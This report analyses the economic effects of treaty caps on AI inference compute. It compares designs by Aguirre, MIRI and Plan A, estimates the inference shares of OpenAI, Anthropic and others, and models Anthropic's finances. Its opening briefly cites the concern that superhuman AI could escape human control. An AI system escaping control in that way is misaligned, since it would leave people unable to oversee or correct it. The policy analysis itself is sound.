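# The economic stakes of capping AI inference compute

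## What is AI inference, and what would a treaty cap limit?

Inference means running a trained artificial intelligence (AI) model to produce output, such as an answer, an image or computer code. Training is the earlier computation that creates the model. Both run on the same kinds of specialized chips, mostly in large data centers.

Some researchers and campaigners want governments to limit these computations by international agreement. They expect that AI systems far more capable than people could escape human control or help someone cause a catastrophe. They focus on computation because it looks easier to police than software, which anyone can copy for almost nothing and send across a border. The chips are expensive, easy to count and very hard to make. *Keep the Future Human* (2025), by the physicist Anthony Aguirre, argues that governments could enforce a limit largely through the few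 companies that make advanced chips and the machines that produce them.

Most proposals for AI treaties put their strictest limits on training. A few would also limit inference, or the chips available for it. No government has yet capped inference, by treaty or otherwise. Customers pay to run models, so an inference limit that held usage down would reduce the sale and use of current products, whereas a training limit would mainly delay the next ones. The size of the reduction would depend on what the limit covers.

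### Making a model and running it

Training sets a model's parameters, the billions or trillions of internal numbers that determine its output. To build a general-purpose model, a developer first feeds it an enormous amount of text, such as a large part of the public internet, while a program keeps adjusting the parameters so that the model gets better at predicting the next piece of text. This first run can take several months. Post-training is any training that follows. For example, the developer may pay people to mark which of two replies to an angry customer is more helpful, then adjust the parameters so that the model gives the preferred kind of reply more often.

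Inference runs a model without changing its parameters. Serving is inference for outside users, paid or free, such as when someone pastes a long email into a chatbot and asks for a three-line version. Internal inference is the developer's own use, such as when an engineer leaves a coding agent, a model that works through many steps with software tools, to look overnight for a bug in the company's programs. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, makes the same basic distinction between training and inference in a report on energy for AI, which describes training as the development of models and inference as their use.

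Training and inference can overlap. A developer can have a finished model write thousands of practice problems with solutions and then train a new model on them. Writing the problems is inference, but it is also a step in making the new model. Aguirre counts the compute used to prepare data toward the new model's training total. If a small model learns from a larger one's outputs, he also adds the compute used to train the larger model. A treaty with separate limits for training and inference would need a rule like this, or developers could relabel work to count it under the other limit.

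### Tokens, FLOP and chips

Models process text in tokens, units that average somewhat less than one English word, and companies usually price usage per million tokens. Engineers measure the arithmetic each token requires in FLOP, where one FLOP is a single arithmetic operation. As a rule of thumb, a model performs about two operations per token for every parameter it uses. For example, a model that uses 500 billion parameters for each token would need roughly 10^12 FLOP, or a trillion operations, to produce one. Real figures vary with the design of the model.

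FLOP measures an amount of computation and FLOP/s measures its speed, like liters and liters per minute. Aguirre proposes a limit on each, 10^27 FLOP in total and 10^20 FLOP/s. A cluster of chips running at 10^20 FLOP/s would take 10^7 seconds, about 116 days, to perform 10^27 operations.

An H100-equivalent (H100e) measures computing capacity in Nvidia H100s, data-center chips rated at about 10^15 operations per second on 16-bit numbers. During inference, the chips spend much of their time waiting for data from memory, so they produce fewer tokens than their rated speed implies. The drafters of a cap would have to choose between limiting rated speed, which inspectors can calculate from a list of chips, and limiting operations actually performed, which would have to be metered.

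### Why some people want to limit more than training

The most detailed training limit comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that has long warned about advanced AI. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would ban new training runs above 10^24 FLOP and monitor those between 10^22 and 10^24. People could keep using existing models, including those trained above the new ceiling, such as DeepSeek-R1, which Scher and colleagues estimate took about 4×10^24 FLOP to train.

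The objection to stopping there is that capability also comes from inference. Barnett, a co-author of the draft, notes in *The Closing Window* (2026) that developers can make current "reasoning" models more capable by running them for longer, without further training. He adds that models able to do AI research could speed up progress just by being run, since they would do the work of finding better algorithms.

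Barnett still prefers to limit training because those limits are easier to enforce. A frontier model (one of the most capable available) may take 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run, so controls on inference would have to cover very small clusters. Scher and colleagues likewise call inference controls more invasive than limits on training, and accept them only if someone has already trained a model that could do catastrophic harm when run. They argue for acting early partly to avoid ever needing an inference cap.

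### Four designs

A cap is binding if it changes behavior by limiting people to less than they would otherwise use. A speed limit of 130 kilometers per hour binds a sports car but not a tractor. Similarly, the same cap can bind one AI user but not another, and much of the difference depends on the unit the cap applies to.

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for international agreements on AI. Four of them name thresholds, and all four limit the total computation in a training run. Two also set a strict limit on speed. Aguirre sets it at 10^20 FLOP/s, and *A Narrow Path* (Andrea Miotti and co-authors, 2025) sets it at 10^19 FLOP/s. The comparison lists both under processing speed, without separating limits on a running AI system from limits on a cluster used for training. Aguirre's definitions show that his limit covers the operation of AI systems.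 The limit in *A Narrow Path* is better treated as a speed limit of uncertain scope than as a second inference cap.

Another proposal, *AI 2040: Plan A* from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, sets a ceiling on capability. The group's announcement of *AI 2040* presents it as a recommendation, not a prediction. In the scenario, the United States and China take joint control of the supply of new chips and move existing ones into data centers that both sides audit. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), a summary by a contributor to the scenario, companies continue to train models and sell access to them, but only in those data centers and only up to the capability ceiling. Both countries raise the ceiling together, at the same rate.

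| Design | What it limits | What it leaves free | Nearest published instance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cap | All inference, or all inference capacity, in a country or the world | The choice of models, and the size and speed of any one system within the total | None from these authors, though the metered chips that Aguirre describes could enforce one |
| Per-system rate limit | Computation per second in one AI system | The number of systems, and so total usage | Aguirre: 10^20 FLOP/s |
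| Frontier-only cap | The running of models above a stated size or capability | Any amount of use of models below the line | Aguirre: no deployment of models above 10^27 FLOP of training; Plan A: a rising capability ceiling |
| Limit on chips made or installed | The stock of chips, or its growth | The split between training and inference, and the output that better software gets from each chip | Scher and colleagues: a halt to production at factories that inspectors cannot track |

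A total cap and a per-system rate limit have nearly opposite effects. Under a total cap, a developer could still put its whole allowance into one enormous system, the case that worries Aguirre most, while ordinary users competed for what remained. A rate limit rules out such a system but lets ordinary usage grow without limit. Anyone estimating the economic cost of "an inference cap" has to specify which one they mean, since a rate limit might cost users very little, while a tight total cap would ration everyone's use.

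Aguirre's chapter *How to not build AGI* describes chips that run only a licensed amount of training or inference, counted in time, FLOP or possibly tokens, before they need fresh permission. He proposes them as a way to switch a model off, but governments could also use them to enforce a total cap by allocating shares of it.

Frontier-only caps overlap with training limits. If a treaty stops everyone from training models above 10^27 FLOP, a separate ban on running such models matters only if someone has already trained one. Aguirre wrote in March 2025 that no system had yet been trained with that much compute, so his proposed ban on deployment would have taken nothing out of service. If the same ban were adopted after developers had crossed the line, they would have to withdraw products that people were using. Whether that would cost less than a total cap is disputed.

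Limits on chips are the least direct of the four, because they would restrict inference only by making chips scarce. Each developer would still decide how to divide its fixed stock between serving customers and developing its next model. Koopmanschap and Barten find caps on chip production in two of the eight proposals, the draft by Scher and colleagues and a 2025 plan by Ananthi Al Ramiah and co-authors. In the discussion under the AI Futures Project's announcement, one participant prefers a similar but looser approach, a variant of Plan A that heavily restricts the supply of compute and lets research on algorithms continue. He guesses that in many cases this alone would gain 15 to 30 years, though he gives no calculation.

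Scher and colleagues also set a threshold of 16 H100-equivalents, about $500,000 worth of chips at 2025 prices. Larger clusters are allowed, but they must be housed in monitored facilities, where they may keep running existing models.

### What 10^20 FLOP/s means in chips

Aguirre equates 10^18 FLOP/s, the level at which he would require reporting, with roughly 1,000 H100s. His cap is a hundred times higher:

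10^20 FLOP/s ÷ 10^15 FLOP/s per H100 = 100,000 H100s.

At the price that Scher and colleagues give, the 100,000 H100-equivalents allowed under the cap would cost about $3 billion. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that 10,000 H100-equivalents draw about 10 megawatts, so a system at the cap would draw around 100 megawatts. The 10^19 FLOP/s figure from Miotti and co-authors would be equivalent to 10,000 H100s.

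A company with a million H100-equivalents, a round number for illustration, has a fleet that runs at 10^21 FLOP/s, ten times the cap. Suppose it uses the whole fleet to serve customers and gives each running copy of its model 100 chips, many more than Barnett's "only a few GPUs". Each copy then runs at 10^17 FLOP/s, a thousandth of the limit, and the company can run 10,000 copies at once. The cap would not bind even if the company bought another million chips. It would bind if the company linked 200,000 chips into one system, such as a very large group of research agents that work on a single problem and share results. That system would run at 2×10^20 FLOP/s, so the company would have to halve it or slow it down.

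This result depends on what counts as one system. For any output, Aguirre traces back every computation that could have changed it, including the outputs of other AI models, and stops where a person significantly changed the input. The rate is the computation behind the next output divided by the time between outputs. Two strangers asking a chatbot for recipes count separately because their conversations don't affect each other's answers, while a thousand agents reading each other's notes count together.

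Aguirre also offers a shortcut for a single model running at a steady rate, where the figure is approximately the speed of the whole cluster performing the inference. Read literally, the shortcut would put a 200,000-chip data center over the limit even if it only answered unrelated questions. The longer definition seems the better guide to his intent, since he refers to a system of "connected neural networks and other software". Even on the literal reading, a company could comply by splitting the data center into two separate clusters. One enforcement method he describes would produce much the same arrangement by giving each chip a list of the other chips it may connect to, which caps the size of any linked group.

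The cap will also allow fewer chips as chips improve. In the same footnote, Aguirre equates 10^18 FLOP/s with only about 100 of Nvidia's newer B200 chips, so his cap would allow 10,000 of them. Much of the tenfold gap between the B200 and the H100 comes from the number format. On 16-bit numbers, a B200 is only two to three times as fast as an H100, and the cap would allow about 40,000 B200s. If a treaty specified a speed but not a number format, the number of chips allowed would be open to a fourfold dispute. Aguirre expects the permitted clusters to shrink and lists this as a drawback of his plan, and he would make both caps adjustable.

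## How much AI compute goes to inference?

Serving outside users takes roughly a quarter to a half of compute at OpenAI and Anthropic, the two developers with usable figures. The figures for the two companies differ, mostly because they measure different things. There is no reliable share for the world as a whole, because other companies probably use most AI chips and little is known about what they use them for.

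### OpenAI and Anthropic

*Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), by the research institute Epoch AI, has the broadest public estimates of who uses AI chips. Epoch AI concludes from reported figures that OpenAI split its 2025 compute about evenly between inference for its products and research and development (R&D), which includes training. In 2024, R&D took the larger share.

According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026), OpenAI reportedly spent $16.3 billion on cloud compute in 2025, about $8 billion of it on R&D. The R&D compute was equivalent to roughly 900,000 H100 chips. R&D includes research and experiments as well as the large final training runs that produce a new model. In earlier work, Epoch AI estimated that research and experiments used most of OpenAI's R&D compute in 2024.

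On October 26, Anthropic submitted its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document a US company files before it sells shares to the public. *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026), by Shane Downing in Tom's Hardware, compares two figures from the filing: the cost of revenue (the cost of running Claude for paying customers) and total spending on compute. In the first half of 2026, the cost of revenue was $2.38 billion and total compute spending was $8.95 billion, so serving paying customers took at most 27% of the total. A year earlier it took at most 44%, or $1.02 billion of $2.33 billion. These are upper limits because the calculation treats the whole cost of revenue as compute, and it may include other costs.

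Compute for serving grew by about 2.3 times over that year, but its share fell because compute for training, research and internal use grew about fivefold.

The share also depends partly on how Anthropic chooses to divide its compute. According to Tom's Hardware, Anthropic runs all its workloads on a single pool of compute and doesn't disclose how it decides the split. Anthropic also reports that customer demand has consistently exceeded its compute, so it could presumably have sold more by shifting compute from research to customers. The 27% therefore doesn't measure how much inference customers wanted to buy.

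### Why the two companies' figures disagree

Some of the gap between OpenAI's half and Anthropic's quarter is real, but some of it comes from accounting.

The 27% leaves out people who use Claude for free. Tom's Hardware estimates that free access cost at most $640 million in the first half of 2026. Adding that brings serving to at most 34%. OpenAI's half already covers everyone who uses its products, around a billion people.

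OpenAI's figure probably leaves out some inference. Customers can also use both companies' models through large cloud providers. Anthropic pays for the chips that serve these customers, so its compute bill includes them. OpenAI did not pay for the chips on which Microsoft ran OpenAI models in 2025, and Epoch AI thinks OpenAI's disclosed capacity probably excludes them. Its high estimate is that these chips equal about 25% of OpenAI's own fleet. Counting them all as inference would raise OpenAI's inference share from 50% to 60%, because a fleet of 100 chips with 50 doing inference would become 125 chips with 75 doing inference.

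The Anthropic percentages are also shares of spending, which can differ from shares of chips. The Tribune's *Anthropic revenue surges 1,127% to USD 17 billion in Q3* (2026) reports that in the third quarter the company bought $5 billion of computing capacity through short-term commitments, at a significantly higher price than in multi-year contracts. If Anthropic uses expensive short-term chips to meet surges in customer demand, serving customers will take a larger share of the money than of the computation.

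Epoch AI uses a press figure of $6.8 billion for Anthropic's cloud spending in 2025. *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes a Wall Street Journal report that gives $7.3 billion, from the draft prospectus. That 7% difference affects the totals much less than whether free users or cloud partners count.

### Google, Meta and Chinese developers

No comparable figure exists for Google. Its finance chief has said that about half of the company's machine-learning compute goes to Google Cloud, which rents chips to outside customers and also runs Google's Gemini models for businesses. Google DeepMind, the company's AI laboratory, draws on both halves. Epoch AI estimates that DeepMind uses 46% of Google's working AI chips, with a range from about a third to two-thirds, and says the estimate involves significant guesswork.

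The same model gives a rough estimate for inference. Epoch AI's central inputs imply that Gemini for businesses used about 600,000 H100e at the end of 2025, or 38% of DeepMind's total of 1.58 million. Consumer uses, such as the Gemini chatbot and AI summaries in Google Search, would raise the share further. However, SemiAnalysis, a research firm that Epoch AI cites, estimated that DeepMind's training takes about 40% of all Google's compute. If DeepMind uses only 46% of Google's compute in total, that leaves 6% for all Gemini inference, or just 13% of DeepMind's use. The two estimates are more consistent if DeepMind's total is near the top of Epoch AI's range. At two-thirds of Google's compute, 40 points would go to training and 27 to inference, so inference would be about 40% of DeepMind's use. These shares are calculated from other people's guesses and shouldn't carry much weight.

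Epoch AI estimates, with wide uncertainty, that Meta uses about half of its working chips for frontier AI and half for recommender systems, the models that choose which posts and advertisements people see. Running a recommender system is also inference. Meta makes trillions of AI-powered recommendations a day and trains these models on thousands of chips, out of a fleet equal to more than two million H100s. This suggests that running the systems takes far more compute than their final training runs, but Epoch AI doesn't estimate how much more.

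Epoch AI's estimates of chip users include no Chinese developer, so this report has no comparable figures for companies such as DeepSeek. Epoch AI's world total does count chips made by Huawei.

### When internal inference counts

All of these splits count internal inference as R&D. Tom's Hardware gives a single figure of at least $5.93 billion for Anthropic's training, research and internal use in the first half of 2026. That figure includes internal inference, such as running coding agents.

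The size of that part is unknown, but one kind of internal inference is growing quickly at OpenAI. Its researchers' use of coding agents, valued at the prices customers pay, has recently doubled about every month, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights* series. At that pace, a use that took 1% of a fixed fleet would take 16% four months later. Growth that fast can't last long, but it could quickly make a split measured in 2025 out of date.

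The table below shows how much the answer depends on the definition of inference. The serving column uses the estimates above, which include free users. The other two columns are illustrative and assume that a quarter or a half of the remaining compute is internal inference.

| Company and period | Serving only (internal inference counts as research) | All inference, if a quarter of the rest is internal inference | All inference, if half of the rest is internal inference |
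|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, first half of 2025 | up to 49% | 62% | 74% |
| Anthropic, first half of 2026 | up to 34% | 50% | 67% |
| OpenAI, 2025, own fleet | about 50% | 63% | 75% |
| OpenAI, 2025, with Microsoft's chips added | up to 60% | 70% | 80% |

Anthropic's inference share for 2026 can be a third or two-thirds, depending on the definition used. The uncertainty about internal inference is larger than any accounting difference between the two companies.

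A cap on serving and a cap on all inference would therefore limit very different quantities. A company with 100 chips might use 34 to serve customers, 16 for internal inference and 50 for training. These numbers are close to Anthropic's for early 2026, if a quarter of its non-serving compute goes to internal inference. If a treaty halved serving, the company could move 17 chips to research. People who want a cap because AI might speed up its own development would consider that a bad result.

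If the treaty instead halves all inference, the company has 25 chips left for both uses. It could stop its internal inference and give customers all 25, cutting their supply by about a quarter. Or it could protect its internal agents and leave customers only 9 chips, a cut of nearly three-quarters. An estimate of what users would lose under a cap on all inference has to assume how the company would divide its chips.

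The two caps also need different inspections. For a cap on serving, inspectors could check sales records and customer traffic. A cap on all inference would require them to tell training from inference inside a developer's own data center, where the same chips can switch between the two.

### The world's chips

Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that manufacturers had sold about 20 million H100e of AI chips by the end of 2025. Because installation takes time, fewer were running: about 16 million H100e if chips start work one quarter after their sale, or about 12 million if the delay is two quarters. Epoch AI converts chips to H100e by their speed on 8-bit numbers, so its counts don't exactly match those in the previous section, which are based on 16-bit speed.

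Epoch AI's central estimates for the end of 2025 are 1.74 million H100e for OpenAI, 1.58 million for Google DeepMind, 1.19 million for Anthropic, about 1 million for Meta Superintelligence Labs (Meta's AI laboratory) and 0.62 million for SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company. These add up to about 6.1 million, which is 38% of the chips in use if 16 million were running and 51% if only 12 million were. However, a longer installation delay would also lower the estimates for Google and Meta, bringing the share back to just under half. Epoch AI concludes that the five probably had less than half of the world's AI compute, which seems right, though only narrowly if installation was slow.

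The estimates for individual companies vary in quality. OpenAI disclosed its own capacity, but Anthropic's figure comes mainly from a memo OpenAI wrote for its own investors, and OpenAI, as a rival, has reason to skew the number. Epoch AI therefore gives Anthropic a wider range, from 0.84 million to 1.72 million H100e.

The rest of the chips probably do several kinds of work. Epoch AI lists the following candidates:

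- smaller developers of language models
- companies that run open-weight models, which anyone can download and use
- models for images, sound, biology and robotics
- recommender systems

Ownership records don't help much in estimating how much AI compute goes to inference. Epoch AI calculates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, but these companies rent many of their chips to others. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use.

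A total cap would have to include or exempt this other work. A cap on every AI chip would also restrict the systems that rank posts on Instagram, which play no part in most arguments for a cap. A cap on language models alone would require inspectors to know what each chip is running.

The stock is also growing quickly, and tripled in H100e terms during 2025. Epoch AI expected similar growth in 2026, and its later *Data Insights* show the computing power of chips sold each quarter multiplying by about 2.5 each year since 2024. If sales in 2026 are 2.5 times those of 2025, the total sold would reach about 53 million H100e by the end of the year. Broadcom, which supplies Google's TPUs (chips designed for AI), shipped about 2 million H100e of them in the third quarter of 2026, more than half the computing power of Google's entire TPU fleet at the end of 2025. Inference capacity is growing even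 faster than the stock, as chips and software for running agents improve.

### Does inference take two-thirds of AI compute?

Inference's share of AI compute depends on whether compute is measured in chips, spending or electricity, and on whether internal inference counts. People often put the share at two-thirds, but they rarely define what they are measuring. Anthropic's accounts for the first half of 2026 show close to the reverse, with at least 66% of compute spending going to training, research and internal use.

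The claim could still be true of the world as a whole. Suppose the five leading developers hold 38% of working chips and use half of them for inference, which is 19% of the world total. For the worldwide inference share to reach 67%, the other 62% of chips would have to spend 77% of their compute on inference. If the leading developers use only a third of their chips for inference, the others would need to spend about 87%.

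Either figure is possible. A company that downloads an open-weight model and runs it for its customers may do almost no training. But many cloud customers rent chips to train their own models, and companies such as Meta also use large amounts of compute to experiment with new recommender systems. Without a breakdown of how this half of the world's chips is used, the two-thirds figure is a guess for them and should not be the baseline for estimating what a cap would cost.

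### Gigawatts and forecasts

Companies increasingly describe their computing capacity by the electrical power it can draw. OpenAI is the only leading developer to have disclosed this figure over time. It reported year-end capacity of about 0.2 gigawatts (GW) in 2023, 0.6 GW in 2024 and 1.9 GW in 2025, the last enough to supply roughly 1.5 million average American homes. OpenAI's memo put Anthropic's capacity at 1.4 GW at the end of 2025.

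To estimate the number of chips from power, Epoch AI assumes that the chips OpenAI added each year matched the mix Nvidia was selling at the time, then divides the added power by what each type of chip needs, including its share of the server and other equipment. An H100 needs about 1,450 watts, so one gigawatt can run about 690,000 of them. The newer GB200 needs about 2,090 watts but counts as 2.53 H100e, so one gigawatt provides about 1.2 million H100e. This greater efficiency explains why OpenAI's computing capacity roughly quadrupled each year while its power tripled. It also means that a cap written in gigawatts, unlike one in H100e, would allow more computing with each generation of chips.

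Epoch AI also estimated OpenAI's fleet from its cloud spending and the market price of chip rental. This gave 1.64 million H100e at the end of 2025, close to the 1.74 million estimated from power. The fleet would be smaller than the power estimate if the disclosed gigawatts include cooling and other overhead, which Epoch AI gives a 10% chance.

Worldwide, 16 million H100e would need about 17 GW at OpenAI's ratio of chips to power. This is a rough conversion, and older, less efficient chips elsewhere would raise the figure.

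Most forecasts of capacity stop well before 2030. OpenAI internally expects a "low double-digit" number of gigawatts in 2027. Epoch AI uses 12 GW as an example, about six times the 2025 level. Some outside forecasters expect OpenAI and Anthropic to have 5 to 6 GW each by the end of 2026. Contracts are the best evidence for later years. The Tribune reports that Anthropic has committed to buy or lease about $895 billion of computing and infrastructure, and expects to incur about $447 billion of that before December 2030. Spread evenly from late 2026, the $447 billion comes to a little over $100 billion a year, compared with $9.9 billion in the third quarter of 2026, an annual rate of about $40 billion.

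None of these forecasts divides capacity between training and inference, and recent trends conflict. OpenAI's inference share rose between 2024 and 2025, while Anthropic's serving share fell between early 2025 and early 2026. This leaves a wide range for 2030. If Anthropic spends $100 billion a year, about $34 billion would go to serving at its early 2026 split, and $50 billion at OpenAI's 2025 split.

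The share of the world's AI compute that goes to inference may also come to depend more on these few companies. In an illustration that Epoch AI calls naive, two developers hold 20% of the world's compute and their fleets grow a third faster each year than the total. They would hold about 40% after two and a half years and around 80% within five. Epoch AI doubts that such growth could continue without a dramatic acceleration of the economy. If something like it happened, the world's inference share would be close to whatever OpenAI and Anthropic chose for their own fleets.

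## How much of AI development does revenue from inference pay for?

Customers' payments for inference covered 96% of Anthropic's operating costs, including research and training, in the first half of 2026. A year earlier they covered about a third, and investors paid for most of the rest. OpenAI was in a similar position in 2025, the latest year for which its accounts are public. A binding cap on inference would therefore take away money that has only recently begun to pay for Anthropic's training. Whether training would slow depends on how long others would be willing to pay for it.

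### How a developer's accounts work

A developer's revenue comes from payments per token and from the fixed monthly subscriptions that individuals can buy, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing opens the books* (2026). A subscriber pays the same fee whether they ask one question that month or a hundred.

The company then subtracts what it spends on serving paying customers, research and development, and sales and marketing. Sales and marketing spending includes fees to partners such as Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which resell Anthropic's Claude models through their cloud services. Operating profit or loss is what remains after these and other running costs, such as administration.

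Anthropic's reported revenue is larger than the amount it receives because it includes partner fees. The company records sales through cloud marketplaces at the full price the customer pays (Collins 2026, *Anthropic, First Read*). Suppose a customer buys $100 of Claude through a marketplace and the cloud company keeps $20 (an invented figure). Anthropic records $100 of revenue and a $20 sales cost. If it recorded only its own share, it would report $80 of revenue and the same profit.

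Anthropic's net loss for the first nine months of 2026 was $104 billion. According to CNN Chile's *Anthropic suma ingresos por US$ 33.242 millones a septiembre* (2026), $94.3 billion of that came from changes in the value of convertible notes and similar instruments. Convertible notes are loans that investors can swap for shares, so when Anthropic's valuation rises, its accounts show a larger debt to the investors. This increase uses no cash, so the operating result is a much better guide to whether customers are paying for the company's work.

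### Anthropic in the first half of 2026

Anthropic had revenue of $16.29 billion and an operating loss of $0.69 billion, so its operating costs were about $16.98 billion. Compute for all purposes made up just over half of those costs.

Tom's Hardware calculates that 85 cents of each dollar of revenue was left after serving costs, and 66 cents after partner fees and marketing as well. For every $100 of revenue, Anthropic therefore spent about:

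- $15 on serving
- $19 on partner fees and marketing
- $70 on everything else, including at least $36 of compute for training, research and internal use

These add up to $104, and the extra $4 is the operating loss. After paying to serve and sell Claude, Anthropic had enough revenue left to pay for about 94% of its remaining costs.

By the same calculation, only 2 cents of each dollar of revenue were left in the first half of 2025 after serving, partner fees and marketing, so investors paid for almost all of the research. Revenue then grew 14-fold in a year, far faster than serving costs.

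Part of that improvement may not last. Anthropic buys most of its compute 12 to 18 months ahead, and demand grew faster than it had planned. Its revenue per dollar of total compute rose from $0.40 in early 2025 to $2.08 in the second quarter of 2026. Tom's Hardware suggests that a shortage of chips, as well as better efficiency, held serving costs down. Anthropic warns that margins may shrink as new hardware arrives before the revenue it is meant to generate.

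Anthropic's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on November 2, adds third-quarter results. Revenue was $16.96 billion, more than in the whole first half, but the company made an operating loss of $567 million. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the company attributed the loss mainly to $5.0 billion of short-term compute and $2.0 billion of non-cash charges for a program that matches employees' donations. Without the donation charges, it would have made an operating profit of about $1.4 billion. The interim accounts are unaudited.

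Price cuts and discounts reduced Anthropic's revenue growth by about $600 million between the second and third quarters, according to *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026). Anthropic's adjusted operating margin, which excludes share-based pay and the donation charges, fell from 19% to 15%.

### OpenAI and Google

OpenAI's leaked audited accounts for 2025 show revenue of $13.07 billion, costs of $34 billion and an operating loss of $20.92 billion, according to Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*. The journalist Ed Zitron reported the figures and the Financial Times verified them. OpenAI has postponed its stock market listing until 2027, so it has not yet had to publish accounts for 2026.

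| Company and period | Revenue | Operating costs | Share of costs that revenue covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, January to September 2025 | $2.5 billion | $7.8 billion | 33% |
| OpenAI, all of 2025 | $13.1 billion | $34.0 billion | 38% |
| Anthropic, first half of 2026 | $16.3 billion | $17.0 billion | 96% |
| Anthropic, third quarter of 2026 | $17.0 billion | $17.5 billion | 97% |

OpenAI and Anthropic looked much alike in 2025, and the share of Anthropic's costs covered by revenue rose from a third to nearly all within a year. The table therefore doesn't show that OpenAI still depends on investors for most of its costs.

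OpenAI also earned much less per dollar spent on inference than Anthropic does now. Subtracting research from OpenAI's reported 2025 cloud spending leaves about $8.3 billion for inference, so each dollar spent on inference brought in about $1.60. Anthropic earned at least $5.40 per dollar in the first half of 2026, with free users included. The OpenAI figure is only a rough guide because it combines leaked accounts with press reports of compute spending.

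Google can pay for AI with money from advertising, which provides most of its revenue and was a large business long before chatbots. *Anthropic's financials are surprisingly strong* (Williams, 2026) finds that Google was one of only two companies, excluding banks, that held more cash than Anthropic at the end of June. Google has still announced plans to raise $80 billion for its AI buildout, according to Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026). Its income from AI products is hard to separate from the rest because, for example, AI summaries in its search engine help sell advertisements.

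### What halving Anthropic's serving would have cost

Anthropic earned about $6.80 in revenue for each dollar it spent serving paying customers in the first half of 2026 ($16.29 billion ÷ $2.38 billion). If a treaty had allowed only half of that serving and prices had stayed the same, Anthropic would have lost about $8.1 billion of revenue and saved at most $1.2 billion in serving costs. The saving could have been much smaller, because Anthropic must pay several of its largest suppliers whether or not it uses the chips.

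Partner fees would have fallen too, since the cloud companies take a share of each sale. The accounts combine these fees with marketing, for a total of about $3.1 billion. The last two columns below show the results if that total had stayed the same and if it had halved. Both are illustrative and assume the full $1.2 billion saving.

| Billions of dollars, first half of 2026 | Actual | Serving halved, fees and marketing unchanged | Serving halved, fees and marketing halved |
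|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 16.3 | 8.1 | 8.1 |
| Serving paying customers | 2.4 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| Partner fees and marketing | 3.1 | 3.1 | 1.5 |
| All other costs | 11.5 | 11.5 | 11.5 |
| Operating loss | 0.7 | 7.6 | 6.1 |

The cap would have cost Anthropic between $5.4 billion and $7.0 billion in six months. For comparison, it spent at least $5.9 billion in that time on compute for training, research and internal use.

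If the cap also counted free users, Anthropic could have reduced its lost revenue by cutting them off first. Free access cost at most $0.64 billion. At that upper estimate, serving all users cost about $3.0 billion, and the cap would have allowed half of that, $1.5 billion. Spending the full $1.5 billion on paying customers would have reduced paid serving by 37% and revenue by about $6.0 billion.

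The example also assumes that all customers are equally profitable, but a company could first turn away the customers who pay least per unit of compute. It could also tighten the usage limits on subscriptions and keep collecting the same fees from subscribers who didn't cancel. Either step would make the loss smaller than $8.1 billion.

Anthropic could probably also have charged more for the remaining half, because it already had more demand than it could serve. If prices had doubled, its revenue would not have fallen. The example is therefore closer to an upper estimate of the company's loss than to a forecast.

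The financial effect of a cap also depends heavily on when it is imposed. In the first half of 2025, Anthropic earned $1.16 billion in revenue and spent $1.02 billion on serving. Halving its serving would have reduced its revenue by about $0.58 billion and saved up to $0.51 billion. A cap then would have made almost no difference to its finances, because it earned so little on each sale.

### Would less revenue mean less training?

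Some people might support a cap on serving because they expect it to slow training too. Customers provide much of the money developers use to train models, and the cap would reduce that revenue. In the Anthropic example, the lost income is about as large as the company's whole bill for research compute. But developers also have other sources of money, some of which could last for years.

Cash is the most immediate source of funding. Anthropic had raised $141.1 billion by the end of June and still had about $131.7 billion in cash and short-term investments, so, as thezvi points out, it had used very little of its investors' money. The balance was almost the same at the end of September, before the company sold shares to the public. The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026) reports that the offering raised $81.3 billion, and that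 AMD, Broadcom, Alphabet, Microsoft, Nvidia and TSMC bought another $26 billion of shares privately. About $79.4 billion of the public offering went to Anthropic and the rest to existing shareholders, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*.

Together these come to about $237 billion. If Anthropic's costs stayed at their third-quarter level of about $70 billion a year, the money would last more than three years with no revenue, or about six and a half years with half of its third-quarter revenue.

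Those costs won't stay level. Anthropic's contracts imply compute spending of a little over $100 billion a year until the end of 2030. If its other costs stayed the same and its revenue stayed at half the third-quarter level, it would lose about $97 billion a year and run out of money in about two and a half years. Even a cap that froze serving at today's level would be a serious problem. Williams argues that Anthropic needs annual revenue of hundreds of billions of dollars to recoup what it has promised to spend.

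After that, the company would need new money from investors. Investors financed most of the industry's research when revenue covered only a third of costs, but they did so because of the revenue they expected later. At its offering price, Anthropic was worth about $1.1 trillion based on shares outstanding, or 16 times its annualized third-quarter revenue. Few people would pay that for a company whose sales a treaty had permanently limited, unless they expected prices to rise a great deal.

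Investors react to news about revenue, and their opinions can move quickly in either direction. CNA's *Anthropic's quarterly loss shrinks, revenue jumps ahead of blockbuster IPO* relays a Reuters report that some current and prospective investors lowered their valuation of Anthropic from about $2 trillion to $1.5 trillion after the company disclosed financial details at an investor event. The shares later rose on their first day of trading, bringing the company's market value to around $2 trillion. Borrowing would be a difficult substitute, since Anthropic's bonds are rated one notch below investment grade and CNA reports doubts about whether investors will keep funding the industry as interest rates rise.

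The cap would also hurt some of the investors. Amazon and Google each hold a stake in Anthropic worth more than $100 billion at the offering price, rent computing power to it and earn fees for reselling Claude. If inference were capped, their shares, cloud businesses and fees could all lose value at the same time. They might still support Anthropic's research to protect their investment, but I would not count on that as long-term funding.

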